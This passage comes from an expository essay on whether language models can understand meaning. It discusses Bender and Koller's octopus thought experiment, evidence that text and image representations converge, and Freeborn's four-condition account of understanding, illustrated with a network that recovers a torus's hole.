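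Bender and Koller grant that a model might learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the data represent what people intended to communicate. Photographs with captions could provide such data. Unlike a class number, a caption such as "two dogs jumping" records what someone chose to say about a picture.

### Do text and images lead to the same structure?

Captions might not be necessary if training on text and training on images produced the same internal structure. Suppose a text model places "red" 1 unit from "orange" and 3.5 from "blue", with "orange" 3 units from "blue", and an image model has three unnamed groups of colours with the same distances between them. Only one way of matching the words to the groups makes every distance agree. (If all three distances were equal, six ways would fit equally well.) A system that found the match would have connected words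 to colours without any labelled examples.

Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2017 study that matched word representations from two languages well enough to translate between them, without being told which words corresponded. They also cite evidence that a language model given a few grounded examples can match its own structure to that of the real world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that image and language models are converging on a shared representation as they improve. They compared which pictures an image model treated as similar with which captions a language model treated as similar, and found that better language models agreed more closely with image models.

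The highest agreement score was about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Huh and colleagues left open how much of the gap was noise. Some of the gap may well persist. Bender and Koller note that the distribution of words may not match the distribution of things. For example, writers seldom mention that a dog has four legs, because readers already know. Piantadosi and Hill acknowledge that models trained on more than text match people's judgements better than text-only models do.

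If the match were close, it would undermine the thought experiment with English text and unconnected photographs, since a model could connect the two by their structure. Bender and Koller accept that, similarly, accurate translation learned from separate texts in two languages would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest it might instead show that translation doesn't require understanding. That answer is harder to give for pictures, because picking out the jumping dogs is a test they chose themselves.

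### Understanding short of human comprehension

Freeborn proposes a concept of understanding that asks for more than a good test score but doesn't require consciousness or linguistic meaning. A system understands some property of a target if it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate internal model of some aspect of the target.
- That model tracks the property without just memorizing examples.
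- Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the model to the target.
- The system itself can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

The test for the second condition is to change things that shouldn't matter and check that the answer stays the same. A digit network that relies on colour fails this test, though it meets the working criterion for learning on digits with their original colours. So understanding in this sense requires the right regularity, while learning requires only some regularity. Such understanding also comes in degrees.

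In one of Freeborn's examples, a network with 4,481 parameters was trained on 262,144 points in space, each paired with a number that is zero on the surface of a ring doughnut and nonzero everywhere else. No label in the training data indicated that the surface had a hole, but the surface extracted from the trained network had exactly one. Freeborn concludes that the network understands this property. The fourth condition poses a difficulty, because a separate program extracted the surface and counted the hole. Freeborn treats this program as the investigator's tool in one note and as part of the system in the next. If it is only a tool, the network contains the information but doesn't itself compute the number of holes.

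Freeborn thinks deep networks often do understand, but in a "fractured" way, with many locally reliable rules instead of a few general principles. He cites a 2025 study that found language models did arithmetic using a collection of partial rules that worked for many numbers, and had neither memorized the sums nor learned the full procedure.

He doesn't give a verdict on language models as a whole. He says researchers should first ask whether a model understands human language, and then whether this gives it any understanding of the world, because the two questions need different evidence and different bridge principles. There is a good case that the octopus understands some properties of the telegrams, since it is directly linked to the cable and can predict replies to new messages. Whether it also understands anything about coconuts depends on whether A's messages count as a stable link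 to them.
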